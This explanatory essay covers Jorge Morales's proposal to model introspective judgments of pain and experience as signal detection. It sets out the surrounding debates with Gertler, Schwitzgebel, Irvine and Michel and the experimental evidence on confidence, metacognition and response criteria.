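# Jorge Morales on introspection as signal detection and the reliability of reports

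## The dispute over introspection before 2018, and how signal detection theory works

Introspection is attending to one's own current conscious experience in order to judge what it is like. Someone who attends to a headache and decides that it throbs is introspecting, and so is someone who checks how vivid their mental picture of a friend's face is. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust such judgments. Jorge Morales, a philosopher and psychologist at Northeastern University, uses a theory of how observers detect faint lights and sounds to address this question. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, he opposes two extreme views, that introspection cannot err and that it is hopeless.

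In *Consciousness, introspection, and subjective measures*, Spener explains that researchers have no agreed way to observe an experience from outside. They can use brain activity or behavior as a marker of experience only if they assume that the marker and the experience occur together. The most direct data come from asking people, so any faults in their reports carry over into the science of consciousness.

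### Infallible or inept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines a judgment as infallible if it cannot be false when someone makes it. René Descartes gave the classic case for such judgments in his *Meditations* of 1641. He held that a dreamer who thinks he sees a light is wrong about the light but cannot be wrong that he seems to see one. Locke, Hume and many later philosophers followed him. They mostly appealed to intuition, since it is hard to imagine being wrong about whether one is in pain.

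Gertler (2001), in *Introspecting Phenomenal States*, proposed how introspective judgments might be secure from error. When a person says "that man" of someone across the room, the words refer to him through a causal chain in which light leaves the man, strikes the eye and produces an experience. A distortion in that chain can make the judgment wrong. Gertler argued that attention picks out an experience without any such chain. The judgment about a headache has roughly the form "it is thus, here and now", and the throbbing itself supplies the "thus". On this account, there is no causal gap between the throbbing and the judgment in which a distortion could arise.

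A judgment of that form has very little content. Gertler's approach in *Renewed Acquaintance* requires only that *some* introspective judgments have this direct tie to what they are about, and she is explicit that people can still be wrong about their own experience. Someone looking at a hen with 48 speckles may wrongly judge that they are having a 47-speckle experience. A blindfolded fraternity pledge who expects a razor at his throat may cry out when an icicle touches it, apparently believing that he is in pain. Gertler therefore recommends extreme caution. She suggests pinching yourself and withholding every belief about the sensation that depends on background assumptions. She finds it nearly impossible to doubt what remains.

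Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thought that even the critics of infallibility had been too mild. They conceded only brief slips, errors of fine detail, and far-fetched cases in which a neurosurgeon interferes with the brain. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argued that most people make gross and lasting mistakes about basic features of their current experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

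One of his examples is the edge of vision. Most people he asks say that a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot of desk, looks sharp at any one moment. Yet the eye sees shape and color in fine detail only within the central one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to notice this, which is to stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side. The card has to come very close to the center before you can tell a jack from a queen.

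The card demonstrates only what the eye can do, and experience might fill in what the eye misses. So Schwitzgebel has people look around the cover of a book while they attend to the parts they are not looking at. Most conclude that clarity falls off a few degrees from the center, and that they were wrong before. He suspects that people normally test each part of the scene by glancing at it, find it sharp every time, and infer that everything is sharp at once. He gives no counts for these conversations. The correction also comes from introspection, but he argues that introspection has still failed even if the second judgment is the mistaken one.

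A second example comes from professional philosophers of mind, who spent a week of a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz on the experience of thinking. They mainly asked whether thought has an experiential character of its own, beyond imagery, inner speech and feelings. In a poll at the end, seventeen said that it does and eight disagreed. They were divided even though all of them had been thinking all week, whereas they could have settled whether the seminar table existed by looking.

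Disagreement of this kind implies error only if the people who disagree have broadly similar experiences. Schwitzgebel argues that they do, since feet and livers vary only within limits, and two people who see and behave almost alike are unlikely to have radically different streams of experience. A defender of introspection could reply that introspecting changes the experience, so each person correctly reports what they find. Schwitzgebel answers that we would then know little about ordinary, unexamined experience, and that people who change their minds, as his book-readers did, would be mistaken in thinking their earlier reports were wrong. These are good reasons to suspect error somewhere, but a split among twenty-five philosophers does not show how often introspection fails.

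Schwitzgebel also draws on uncertainty. Few people can say whether joy always feels the same, or whether it is in the head or the chest, as readily as they could say how many wheels a car has. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks inward, finds no anger, and later decides that she read his face better than he introspected. He counts bafflement as a failure too, because a capacity that gives no answer is as unreliable as one that gives a wrong answer.

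Schwitzgebel does concede that it is hard to go badly wrong about a really vivid pain, or about the redness of a bright object seen straight on. He complains that defenders of introspection rely on these cases alone, when people confuse mild pains with itches and tingles. In *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, Schwitzgebel (2013) calls himself a "despairing and conflicted friend" of introspection, a milder position than the one Morales presents as the second extreme. Morales puts the vivid pain and the doubtful itch on a single scale and asks for a theory that explains why judgment is good at one end and poor at the other.

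### Eriksen's objection

Psychologists had argued earlier about whether introspection is reliable. By the early twentieth century, laboratories that relied on trained introspectors could not agree on whether thought without imagery exists, and behaviorists used such disagreements to dismiss the method. Researchers who studied the senses gradually replaced the instruction "tell me if you experience a flash" with "tell me if the light flashes", and made participants guess when they felt unsure.

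Charles Eriksen, an American experimental psychologist, applied the distrust of reports to research on subliminal perception, the supposed influence of stimuli that people do not consciously perceive. Typically, the evidence was that participants said they had seen nothing, yet did better than chance when they had to guess what had been there. As Spener recounts, Eriksen objected in 1960 that such reports reflect response bias, a tendency to favor one answer over another. A cautious participant may glimpse something and still report seeing nothing.

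Blake (2020), in *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*, reviews the experiments that Eriksen considered. In one, from 1958, Dixon flashed twelve words too dimly and briefly for anyone to identify, and asked participants to guess each one. No guess was right. A week later the participants matched their old guesses to the real words more often than chance predicts, and Dixon concluded that they had perceived the words unconsciously. Fuhrer and Eriksen replicated the result, but their control conditions, which included inverted words, suggested that participants had apparently picked up features of a word's shape, such as the number of letters, even when they could not read it. In several other studies, participants performed above chance on trials where they claimed no confidence at all, which Eriksen took as a further reason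 to doubt their reports.

Eriksen preferred to measure awareness by performance. If people cannot detect a stimulus better than chance, they do not perceive it, and if they can, they perceive it consciously. Most researchers accept the first claim, but the second is contentious because the case for *unconscious* perception also rests on above-chance guessing, which Eriksen's rule would count as conscious perception by definition. In the 1980s, the psychologists Cheesman and Merikle therefore placed the start of conscious perception at the point where people stop claiming that they only guess. They acknowledged the drawback that participants then set their own thresholds.

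### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory (SDT) began as a mathematical method for evaluating radar, and psychologists adapted it to perception in the 1950s. It separately measures how well an observer can tell a signal from its absence and how readily the observer says "yes".

In a simple detection experiment, a person sits in a dark room and a faint light comes on in some trials. After each trial, the person answers "yes" or "no" to whether they saw it. Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces an internal response, which represents the strength of the sensory evidence. Random noise, in the light or in the nervous system, makes this response vary from trial to trial even when the light stays the same. Over many trials without the light, the internal responses form a bell curve called the noise distribution. Trials with the light form a second bell curve, the signal-plus-noise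 distribution, which is centered higher on the same scale. The weaker the light, the closer together the curves are and the more they overlap. A response in the overlap could have come from either kind of trial.

The observer therefore needs a rule, which SDT represents as a criterion, the level of internal response above which the observer answers "yes". A "yes" is a hit if the light was on and a false alarm if it was off. A "no" is a miss if the light was on and a correct rejection if it was off. The distance between the curves depends on the light and the person's senses, which the person mostly cannot control, but the criterion is easy to shift. People become liberal when rewarded for hits, saying "yes" on weaker evidence, and conservative when penalized for false alarms.

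The observer also judges confidence with two further cut-offs, one above the detection criterion and one below it. A response above the upper cut-off yields a confident "yes", a response below the lower one yields a confident "no", and a response between them yields an unsure answer.

Morales illustrates this with a passer-by looking into an alley at night, where a man is standing. In the first scenario, the lamp is on. The man's face produces a strong internal response, which exceeds both the detection criterion and the upper confidence cut-off, so the passer-by is sure that someone is there. In the second, the lamp is off. The response falls just short of the criterion, so the passer-by takes the face for a shadow and judges, without much confidence, that the alley is empty. In the third, the lamp is still off, but the passer-by has heard that a robber is on the run in the neighborhood.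 The face produces the same response as in the second scenario, but the passer-by has lowered the criterion and now judges, still unsure, that someone is there. Hearing the news turned a miss into a hit without making the passer-by any better at telling a face from a shadow. The lowered criterion will also produce more false alarms when the alley is empty, but the example doesn't show this because a man is present in all three scenarios.

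To measure the two quantities, an experimenter needs only two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of light-on trials that got a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of light-off trials that got a "yes". Then sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

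The formulas for d′ and c follow from the picture. The noise curve has a mean of 0, the signal-plus-noise curve has a mean of d′, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is at k. The false-alarm rate is the area under the noise curve above k, so z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the area under the signal-plus-noise curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two means. This value is negative for a liberal criterion and positive for a conservative one.

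Suppose three observers have equally good eyes and differ only in caution:

| Observer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

Judged by hits alone, the liberal observer would appear to have the best eyesight and the conservative observer the worst. In dimmer light, with d′ at 0.5, even the neutral observer has only about 60 percent hits, with 40 percent false alarms.

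k cancels only if the two curves have the same spread, which is called the equal-variance assumption. If the signal-plus-noise curve has a mean of 2 but a standard deviation of 1.25, the formula gives a d′ of 1.7 with the criterion at 0.5 and 1.9 with the criterion at 1.5, so a change in caution looks like a change in sensitivity. Researchers can guard against this by collecting hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria and plotting one against the other. The shape of this plot, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, shows whether the spreads differ.

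Some writers have concluded from SDT that every report is contaminated, because every report involves a decision. Spener thinks this conclusion is too strong. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, for example, the light appears in one of two intervals and the observer says which. The observer still decides, but a well-designed task gives no reason to favor either answer, so the decision adds no bias.

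This defense does not answer Eriksen's worry about reports of awareness. Rewards and penalties shift the point at which people say they saw something, and it is hard to believe that a reward for saying "yes" makes a faint light conscious. The formulas also can't remove this bias from reports of experience the way they remove it from reports of the light. Calculating H and F requires a record of the trials on which the target was present, and no accepted measure provides that record for another person's experience.

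## Morales's account of introspection, from the 2018 thesis to the journal paper

Morales first set out his account in his Columbia University doctoral thesis, *The Strength of the Mind* (Morales Ladrón de Guevara, 2018). Its second chapter introduces introspective signal detection theory (iSDT), which models judgments about one's own experiences on judgments about faint lights and sounds. He reworked that chapter into *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, a paper for the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science that he later cites with the date 2021. The thesis extends the model to thoughts and desires as well as sensations, whereas the journal paper deals with pains, mental images and perceptual experiences and mentions thoughts and desires only as possible extensions. *Mental strength* (Morales, 2023) later developed the thesis's first chapter, on the intensity of experience.

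### An ordinary capacity

Morales assumes that introspection is a "garden-variety" capacity that, like sight or memory, should work well in some conditions and badly in others. He offers this as a reasonable starting point and leaves it to others to show that introspection is special. If he is right, introspection needs calibration, which means finding the conditions in which it is accurate. There would be nothing to calibrate if introspection never erred or always did, as some people think.

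Morales requires a theory of introspection to cover both successes and failures and to explain why they happen, preferably by the same mechanism. He argues in the 2018 thesis that rival accounts fall short of this. Gertler's account of judgments of the form "it is thus" leaves out ordinary judgments such as "the pain in my left leg is getting worse", which describe an experience instead of pointing to it. Schwitzgebel holds that introspection draws on perception, memory and attention, but doesn't explain why it should be so much less reliable than they are. Bayne and Spener blame errors on theoretical concepts that enter the judgment, which doesn't explain errors in plainer judgments. A critic could answer that introspection is several processes, each of which fails in its own way. Morales allows for this, since he prefers a single mechanism only if other things are equal.

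Signal detection theory (SDT) explains both good and poor performance in vision by the strength of an internal response. In Morales's introspective version, iSDT, the experience takes the place of the visual stimulus and produces an introspective response, which is the internal evidence for the judgment. A more intense experience tends to produce a stronger response, which makes an accurate judgment more likely. Nobody has observed an introspective response. Morales points out that the perceptual response in SDT is also a hidden variable, though researchers have used that one to make successful predictions for decades.

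### Mental strength

Morales calls the felt intensity of an experience its mental strength, and describes it as how much of the stream of consciousness the experience takes up. When you stub your toe, the pain fills your mind for a few seconds, then fades, and you remember that you are late for work. Experiences can be ranked by mental strength but not compared as ratios, so a toothache can be stronger than a headache but not meaningfully twice as strong.

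Morales argues that pains, images and sights all share this quantity, strength, because they compete with one another. A bad pain can stop a person noticing anything else, and a vivid daydream can stop them noticing the room. He rejects limited attention as an alternative explanation because attention changes strength only within limits. Full attention doesn't make a weak pain excruciating, and distraction rarely removes an excruciating one. He also argues that a toe has to hurt before the pain can attract attention.

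Mental strength is broader than sensory intensity. Dental patients given the painkiller fentanyl rated electrical stimulation of a nerve as less intense than before but just as unpleasant. Morales thinks unpleasantness and worry also contribute to a pain's overall strength. If so, iSDT implies that brooding on a mild pain could make it easier to introspect. This is plausible for judging whether the pain is there, but less plausible for judging exactly where it is.

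The theory may seem circular, since we seem to know by introspection that experiences differ in intensity. Morales answers that the theory needs only comparisons between experiences. A person can misjudge the exact brightness of several lamps and still see that some are brighter than others.

Strong experiences do not guarantee accurate judgments. Noise, such as a lapse of attention or a competing experience, can give an intense pain a weak introspective response on a given occasion. Even a strong response doesn't determine the judgment by itself, because a painless experience could have produced the same response, and the person's criterion determines whether they judge that they are in pain. The intensity of an experience also doesn't always match its physical cause. Phantom limb pain can be severe although the limb is gone, while someone with a lot of adrenaline may barely feel a serious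 injury.

Introspecting a mental state may also change it, for instance by making a pain more intense. The philosopher Christopher Hill used this to argue against comparing introspection with perception, since looking at a table does not change the table. Morales replies that detectors often alter what they detect, as a thermometer slightly alters the temperature of what it measures. He adds that attending to an object also changes how it looks.

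### Five cases of pain

Morales applies the model to a series of dental cases. In the first, you wake with a terrible toothache and the dentist asks whether you are sure you are in pain. The response far exceeds both the detection criterion and the upper confidence cut-off, so you answer "yes" and find the question odd. The model also allows for a rare miss, in which an equally strong pain produces a weak response and you judge, with little confidence, that nothing hurts.

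An hour after you take powerful painkillers, the pain is mild. The response it produces falls just short of the criterion, so you sincerely but wrongly say the pain has gone. Now suppose you have had toothaches before and know that painkillers take several hours to remove them completely. The pain and the response are the same, but you need less evidence to conclude that you are still in pain, so you correctly say that it hurts, although you are unsure.

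In the last case, which Morales calls dental fear, he stipulates that you feel no pain. You are frightened and under a strong local anesthetic for a routine cleaning. As the dentist approaches with a loud instrument, you yelp and report intense pain before anything has touched you. Dentists do meet patients like this, including some whose tooth nerves have been removed.

Morales offers two explanations of the false alarm. Fear and the vibration of the instruments may raise the introspective response to a painless experience until it exceeds the criterion. Or fear may lower the criterion so far that even the usual weak response exceeds it. Both could happen together. Yes-or-no reports may not distinguish the two explanations, because if fear raises the responses to painful and painless experiences equally, hits and false alarms increase just as they would with a lower criterion.

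The patients might also really be in pain. In the thesis, Morales considers this and finds it simpler to suppose that they misjudge what they feel. In the journal paper, he argues that physical pain should be nearly impossible without working nerves. His own example of phantom limb pain weakens that argument, because it shows that intense pain does not require signals from the place that hurts. The patients' later behavior doesn't settle the matter either. Once they learn that the dentist had not touched them, they stop reporting pain but insist that it hurt the first time. The explanation could have changed their experience or only their judgment of it.

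Morales accepts that overlooking a pain, or wrongly believing that you have one, sounds strange. He argues that intuition is a poor guide here, because introspection would not reveal its own mistakes and other people cannot easily correct them.

### The cases in numbers

The figures below are invented to illustrate the model and are not Morales's. Pain is assumed to be present half the time.

| Case | d′ | c | "Yes" when in pain | "Yes" when not in pain | "Yes" is right | "No" is right |
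|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pain, neutral criterion | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Mild pain, neutral criterion | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Mild pain, liberal criterion | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 63% | 76% |

A person with mild pains and a liberal criterion detects as many of them as a person with strong pains and a neutral criterion. If we counted only hits, the two would seem equally good introspectors. But the person with mild pains also reports pain half the time when there is none, so their "yes" is right only 63 percent of the time. Their "no" is more trustworthy than it would be with a neutral criterion, because they give it only when the evidence for pain is quite weak.

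The experienced patient can still have a good reason to use a liberal criterion. Suppose nine in ten patients are still in pain an hour after taking the painkiller. With the same d′ of 1, the liberal criterion then gives the right answer 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the neutral one.

Morales makes no such calculation. He says that iSDT in its current form uses SDT's insights "rather than its strict mathematical formulations". In the thesis, he notes that more than half a century of experiments on perception supports SDT's assumptions, such as bell-shaped distributions and the independence of sensitivity from bias. It is not yet known whether these assumptions also hold for introspection, and he sketches an experiment with heat and electric shocks as a start.

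### Replies to infallibilists and skeptics

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued against treating introspection as a kind of inner perception. He reasoned that if it were, a person could be "self-blind". They could understand what pain is and be in extreme pain, yet have no introspective access to it. Shoemaker called this nonsense. He held that a rational person in a mental state will necessarily believe that they are in it, if certain background conditions hold.

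Morales objects that this principle leaves out intensity. iSDT also predicts that people will nearly always know when they are in extreme pain, but it doesn't predict that they will usually know when the pain is very weak. He also cites experiments in which people's self-monitoring is impaired while their perception is normal, though he grants that none shows complete self-blindness. A defender of Shoemaker could include working self-monitoring among the background conditions, but the principle would then imply little about how often ordinary people are right.

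Another objection takes Descartes's point about seeming and applies it to pain. On this view, appearance and reality coincide for pain, so if you seem to be in pain, you are in pain, and the frightened dental patient could not be wrong. In the thesis, Morales answers that "seem" can refer either to the experience itself or to what a person judges. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently angled fins at their ends look unequal even to someone who has measured them and judges them equal. Likewise, he argues, judging that you are in pain does not create a pain.

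The illusion clearly separates how the lines look from what a person judges about the lines. But it doesn't show that a person can be wrong about how the lines *look*, which is the possibility Descartes's followers deny. Morales also cites a study by Kevin Reuter of English and German phrases on the internet, which found that people used "feel pain" more often for minor pains and "have pain" more often for severe ones. He thinks people say "feel" when they suspect that their judgment may not match their experience. But they may just be unsure whether a faint sensation should be called pain.

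Morales argues against skeptics that hesitation is a poor sign of unreliability. The experienced dental patient is correct despite being unsure, while the frightened one is certain of something false. Confidence depends partly on where people place their confidence cut-offs, which can change while their sensitivity stays the same. A single hesitant report therefore does not show that introspection is unreliable. Widespread hesitation is harder to dismiss as evidence of unreliability, because if the cut-offs stay fixed, weaker signals produce more errors and more unsure answers.

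### Evidence from metacognition and peripheral vision

Morales's main evidence that self-monitoring can fail on its own comes from research on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own mental performance. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014), Fleming, Ryu and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven with temporal lobe damage and nineteen healthy people. In each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program adjusted the difficulty so that all three groups got about 65 percent right.

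The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They calculated the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same match between confidence and accuracy, and divided it by the participant's actual d′. A participant who scores 1 makes ideal use of the available evidence when rating confidence. Healthy participants averaged 0.88 and the temporal lobe group 0.84, but the prefrontal group only 0.46. The prefrontal patients saw the dots as well as the others did and were equally confident on average, but were much worse at telling when they had made a mistake. They averaged 1.04 when judging their memory for words, so the damage had not impaired self-monitoring in general.

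Morales grants that judging one's answers differs from introspecting one's experience. He connects the two through work by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau, in which confidence ratings and visibility ratings gave nearly identical results. Fleming and colleagues are more cautious. They think visibility and confidence can probably diverge, and they did not design their experiment to study visibility. Their experiment included only seven patients and did not measure experience, so it supports Morales's claim mainly by analogy.

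A second group of experiments holds performance constant while confidence changes. Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, showed fifteen people a striped patch in visual noise for 33 milliseconds and asked whether it tilted left or right. In half the conditions, they halved the contrast of both the stripes and the noise, which left the ratio of signal to noise unchanged. They detected no difference in d′, and their statistical comparison favored no effect by about nine to one. Yet people were more confident about the high-contrast patches and answered about 30 milliseconds faster, so the two conditions differed in response speed as well as confidence.

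Morales suggests that the high-contrast patches produced stronger experiences, which raised confidence without improving performance. If so, mental strength can vary while the perceptual signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed. But participants rated their confidence, not the intensity of what they saw. The experiment also didn't test iSDT's central prediction that people introspect stronger experiences more accurately.

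Morales also draws on peripheral vision, which feels richer than it is. Some researchers attribute this to "subjective inflation". *Defending subjective inflation* (Knotts, Michel and Odegaard, 2020) defines it as a difference in subjective ratings between two conditions in which people perform equally well. Morales takes inflated experiences to be strong experiences that rest on weak perceptual signals.

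Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, review one experiment often cited as evidence for inflation. Participants judged the tilt of a striped patch at the edge of vision, either alone or between two other patches that made it harder to identify. When they answered wrongly, they were more confident about the crowded patch than about the isolated one. Beatson and colleagues object that the experiment never compared the edge of vision with the center. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (2021) made that comparison, with people attending to both places, and found no inflation. The paper speculates that inflation matters mainly where people are not paying attention.

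Even when ratings are inflated, they might not reflect experience. Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, questioned the link between decisions about a stimulus and how it looks. As Knotts, Michel and Odegaard present the objection, a shift in criterion after perception has no bearing on experience, while a shift within perception is just the brain filling in missing detail. They reply that filling-in and inflated ratings could in theory occur separately. This answers the objection that inflation is just filling-in, but defining inflation by ratings still leaves open whether a higher rating means a richer experience.

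The question matters for Schwitzgebel's example of the desk, where people say a wide area looks sharp all at once. Schwitzgebel thinks they misdescribe their experience. If the experience is inflated, as Morales supposes, the area does look sharp to them, and they are mistaken only about how much their eyes take in. The ratings fit both accounts, and so does iSDT, which can treat the report of sharpness as a false alarm on Schwitzgebel's account or as a hit on Morales's.

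## Objections, and attempts to check human reports, since 2019

Researchers can't tell whether a whole desk really looks sharp to people, or whether people only say it does, without evidence of the experience other than the report. iSDT faces the same difficulty with every experience it covers, because nobody has an independent record of, for example, when another person was in pain.

Without that list, the same answers could come from very different introspectors, and a researcher could not tell which. In the invented dental figures, one person has mild pains (d′ of 1), a liberal criterion, and is in pain half the time. Another has strong pains (d′ of 2), a neutral criterion, and is in pain three-quarters of the time. Both say "yes" on 67 percent of occasions, but a "yes" is right 63 percent of the time for the first person and 94 percent of the time for the second.

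### Reports as measurements

In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel treats the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine as the most straightforward skeptic about checking introspective reports. In 2019 Irvine defended what she calls "dark pessimism", the view that such reports will probably never be able to settle disputes about consciousness. Her argument is about introspective reports in general, not Morales's model, but that model, iSDT, needs the kind of measurement she doubts.

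Irvine compares reports with the early measurement of temperature. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, showed only which of two things was hotter. To compare one instrument with another, scientists needed fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Irvine is willing to grant that people can rank their experiences, much as a thermoscope ranks temperatures, but she argues that introspection has no fixed points.

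In Irvine's example, a triangle appears on a screen for 50 milliseconds. People say whether they saw any shape, and then rate how clear their experience was. In a harder version, they must say whether the shape was a triangle or a square. Irvine expects lower clarity ratings in the harder version, although the triangle, and presumably the experience, is the same. She cites experiments in which these ratings vary with the difficulty of the task and with people's confidence in their answers. Even the point at which people report "no experience" shifts, so it cannot serve as a fixed zero point for the scale.

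iSDT can describe this as a change of criterion. Morales also needs only rankings to establish that experiences differ in strength, and Irvine grants him those. But rankings do not reveal how often someone who says "it hurts" is right.

Irvine argues that to compare reports with behavior or brain activity, researchers would first have to decide which behavior or brain activity indicates consciousness, a question the reports were supposed to help answer. She adds that researchers tend to ignore reports that conflict with other evidence, and learn little from reports that agree with it. She also doubts that studying introspection itself will help much, because the many factors that influence it differ between tasks and people.

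### Calibrating one imperfect measure against another

Michel argues that researchers can calibrate a measure by checking it against another that they know to be faulty. Scientists checked the first thermoscopes against sensations of hot and cold, which sometimes mislead. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in warm water and hot to one that has just been in cold water, but it cannot be both. Thermoscopes agreed with sensation in ordinary cases and avoided this contradiction, so scientists had good reason to trust them more than sensation.

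Michel checks reports of consciousness by comparing them with performance. Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen every few seconds, and you press a button when you see it. A high d′ is good evidence that you are conscious of the picture, because people are more likely to be conscious of what they see well. Performance is a worse guide in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can identify things they deny seeing. Michel assumes that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, so he trusts the denial. A method based on reports would therefore be better than performance if it matched performance in easy cases and also correctly showed that people with blindsight are not conscious of the things they deny seeing. Michel thinks this calibration is possible and under way, but he does not claim that anyone has completed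 it.

Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but finds gaps in the argument. In the water example, the two hands give contradictory sensations, so we can tell without a thermometer that sensation has failed. People with blindsight, by contrast, consistently say that they see nothing, and some researchers think they have poor but conscious vision that they fail to acknowledge. A skeptic can say that we should suspend judgment when their reports conflict with their performance, just as we should when two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining.

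Mckilliam proposes looking for several bodily or behavioral effects that accompany reports, and asking what best explains them all. His example is visual imagery, which some people, called aphantasics, say they lack. When one eye sees a red grid and the other a green one, people see them alternate. Imagining the green grid beforehand makes people more likely to see it first, but Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in aphantasics. In other experiments, frightening stories raised aphantasics' skin conductance less than other people's, although frightening pictures affected both groups similarly. Aphantasics' pupils responded normally to real brightness but not to imagined brightness.

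Suppose someone reports vivid images but shows none of these effects. If researchers can find no fault in the tests, the best explanation may be that the person is wrong about having images. Someone who denies having images but shows all the effects is harder to interpret, because they might have unconscious imagery. Mckilliam would then look for other evidence that some people have only unconscious imagery. If a thorough search found none, he would conclude that the person's introspection had failed.

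The evidence on imagery is still mixed. In a mental rotation task, people who reported weak imagery took longer when they had to turn an object further, which is the usual pattern. Trying not to imagine a red apple also affected which color people saw first. The philosopher Bence Nanay takes this as a sign that unconscious imagery produces the effect.

Even if these tests prove valid, they are best suited to finding people who are generally wrong about their imagery. The errors iSDT describes are intermittent, as when a patient overlooks a mild pain on one occasion and notices it on the next. Michel's methods have a similar limit. They infer consciousness from patterns across many trials, so they might show that misses are common but not which reports were misses.

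### Matching heat against electric shock

In the 2018 thesis, Morales Ladrón de Guevara proposed an experiment that does not require knowing what a participant really feels. A patch heats one leg at a fixed level while an electrode shocks the other. The participant turns a knob until the shock hurts as much as the heat. Heat might cause a burning, spread-out pain and the shock a stinging, focused one, so the participant must compare their intensity and ignore other differences. Matching one shock to another would be less demanding, because the participant could judge whether the two pains felt the same overall.

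The participant makes this match tens or hundreds of times, with the heat at either 75 or 25 percent of the stimulation range. iSDT predicts that the knob settings will vary more at 25 percent, where the pain is weaker and harder to separate from noise. Morales, who calls the design "just a sketch", would use the difference in variability as an indirect measure of how much mental strength improves introspection.

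Consistent settings would show that a participant's judgments are repeatable, but not that they are accurate. Someone who always underrated burning pain would set the shock too low every time. Inconsistent settings would not show that the judgments are inaccurate either, because the pain itself might vary while the participant judges it correctly.

Comparing the two heat levels raises another problem. Morales notes that pain increases roughly in proportion to heat, whereas a slightly stronger shock hurts a lot more. A small turn of the knob therefore changes the pain more at high intensities, which could make the settings less variable at the higher heat level even if introspection were no better. Suppose pain on a scale of 0 to 100 is the square of a current from 0 to 10, and a participant always matches the pain to within 5 points. The settings would range from about 4.5 to 5.5 at a pain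 of 25, and from about 8.4 to 8.9 at a pain of 75. The range shrinks by over 40 percent although the judgments are equally precise. Morales would keep the two heat levels only a few degrees apart, which would reduce the effect. Researchers could also convert the settings into units of pain, but they would need reports to work out the conversion.

### A changed experience or a changed criterion

Michel, in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, separates Eriksen's worry about cautious participants from a harder problem. Peters and Lau (2015) reduced the effect of caution by having people judge the tilt of two patterns in turn, then bet on one of the judgments. Sometimes one display contained no pattern, which the participants did not know. If people judged the tilt of the real pattern better than chance but bet on it no more often than on the blank, the researchers would conclude that the participants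 had perceived it unconsciously. Caution gives a person no more reason to bet on one display than on the other, so it should not affect the result.

Michel's "new criterion problem" is that a change in the measured criterion may reflect a change in experience. Suppose people see lines of 5 or 7 centimeters and call a line "long" if it looks longer than 6. Adding the inward-pointing fins of the Müller-Lyer illusion makes every line look shorter. People then say "long" less often for both lengths, so c rises while d′ stays the same. The results would be the same if people saw the lines correctly but preferred to answer "short".

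This makes Morales's dental cases difficult to test. He can stipulate that the experienced patient has the same pain as before but a lower criterion. In a real patient, expecting the pain to last might make the tooth hurt more, which would change the reports in the same way as a lower criterion.

Michel sees no general solution, but he describes experiments that solve the problem in particular cases. Gallagher and colleagues (2019) showed people dots moving left, which makes later dots seem to move right. In another condition, they told people which direction to choose when unsure. Both procedures biased people's answers similarly, but only seeing the leftward movement changed how much evidence they needed before they felt confident. This suggests that the movement changed what they saw, while the instruction changed only how they answered. Confidence would not distinguish these effects if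 a procedure changed both people's readiness to give an answer and their readiness to feel sure of it, as fear at the dentist's might well do.

In another experiment, Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues (2022) biased judgments of line length with either the Müller-Lyer illusion or rewards. Both changed people's answers, but only the illusion changed the length of the line when people reproduced it. Morales's matching task could serve a similar purpose for pain. If expecting pain made patients say "yes" more often but left the matching shock unchanged, a lower criterion would be a likelier explanation than a change in the pain itself.

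### Criterion placement and brain activity

In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel imagines experimenters paying him $100 each time he says he is guessing, and admits he would say so every time. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (eLife, 2025), Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues tested the effect of real incentives on reports and on measures of brain activity.

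In two experiments, people watched a rapid stream of textures, one of which sometimes contained a square, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). Participants in one experiment pressed a button when they saw the square. A different group used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from 0 for "no experience" to 3 for "a clear experience", and the researchers counted any answer above 0 as a "yes". Participants heard an unpleasant tone and received a small fine for misses in some blocks of trials and for false alarms in others.

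| Response | Penalty for | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Misses | −0.30 | 2.12 |
| Button press | False alarms | 0.73 | 2.39 |
| Four-point scale | Misses | −0.59 | 1.29 |
| Four-point scale | False alarms | 0.60 | 1.59 |

The penalties changed the criterion by more than 1 in both experiments, but d′ by only about 0.3. The people using the four-point scale shifted their criterion even though the researchers had told them to keep basing their answers on what they experienced.

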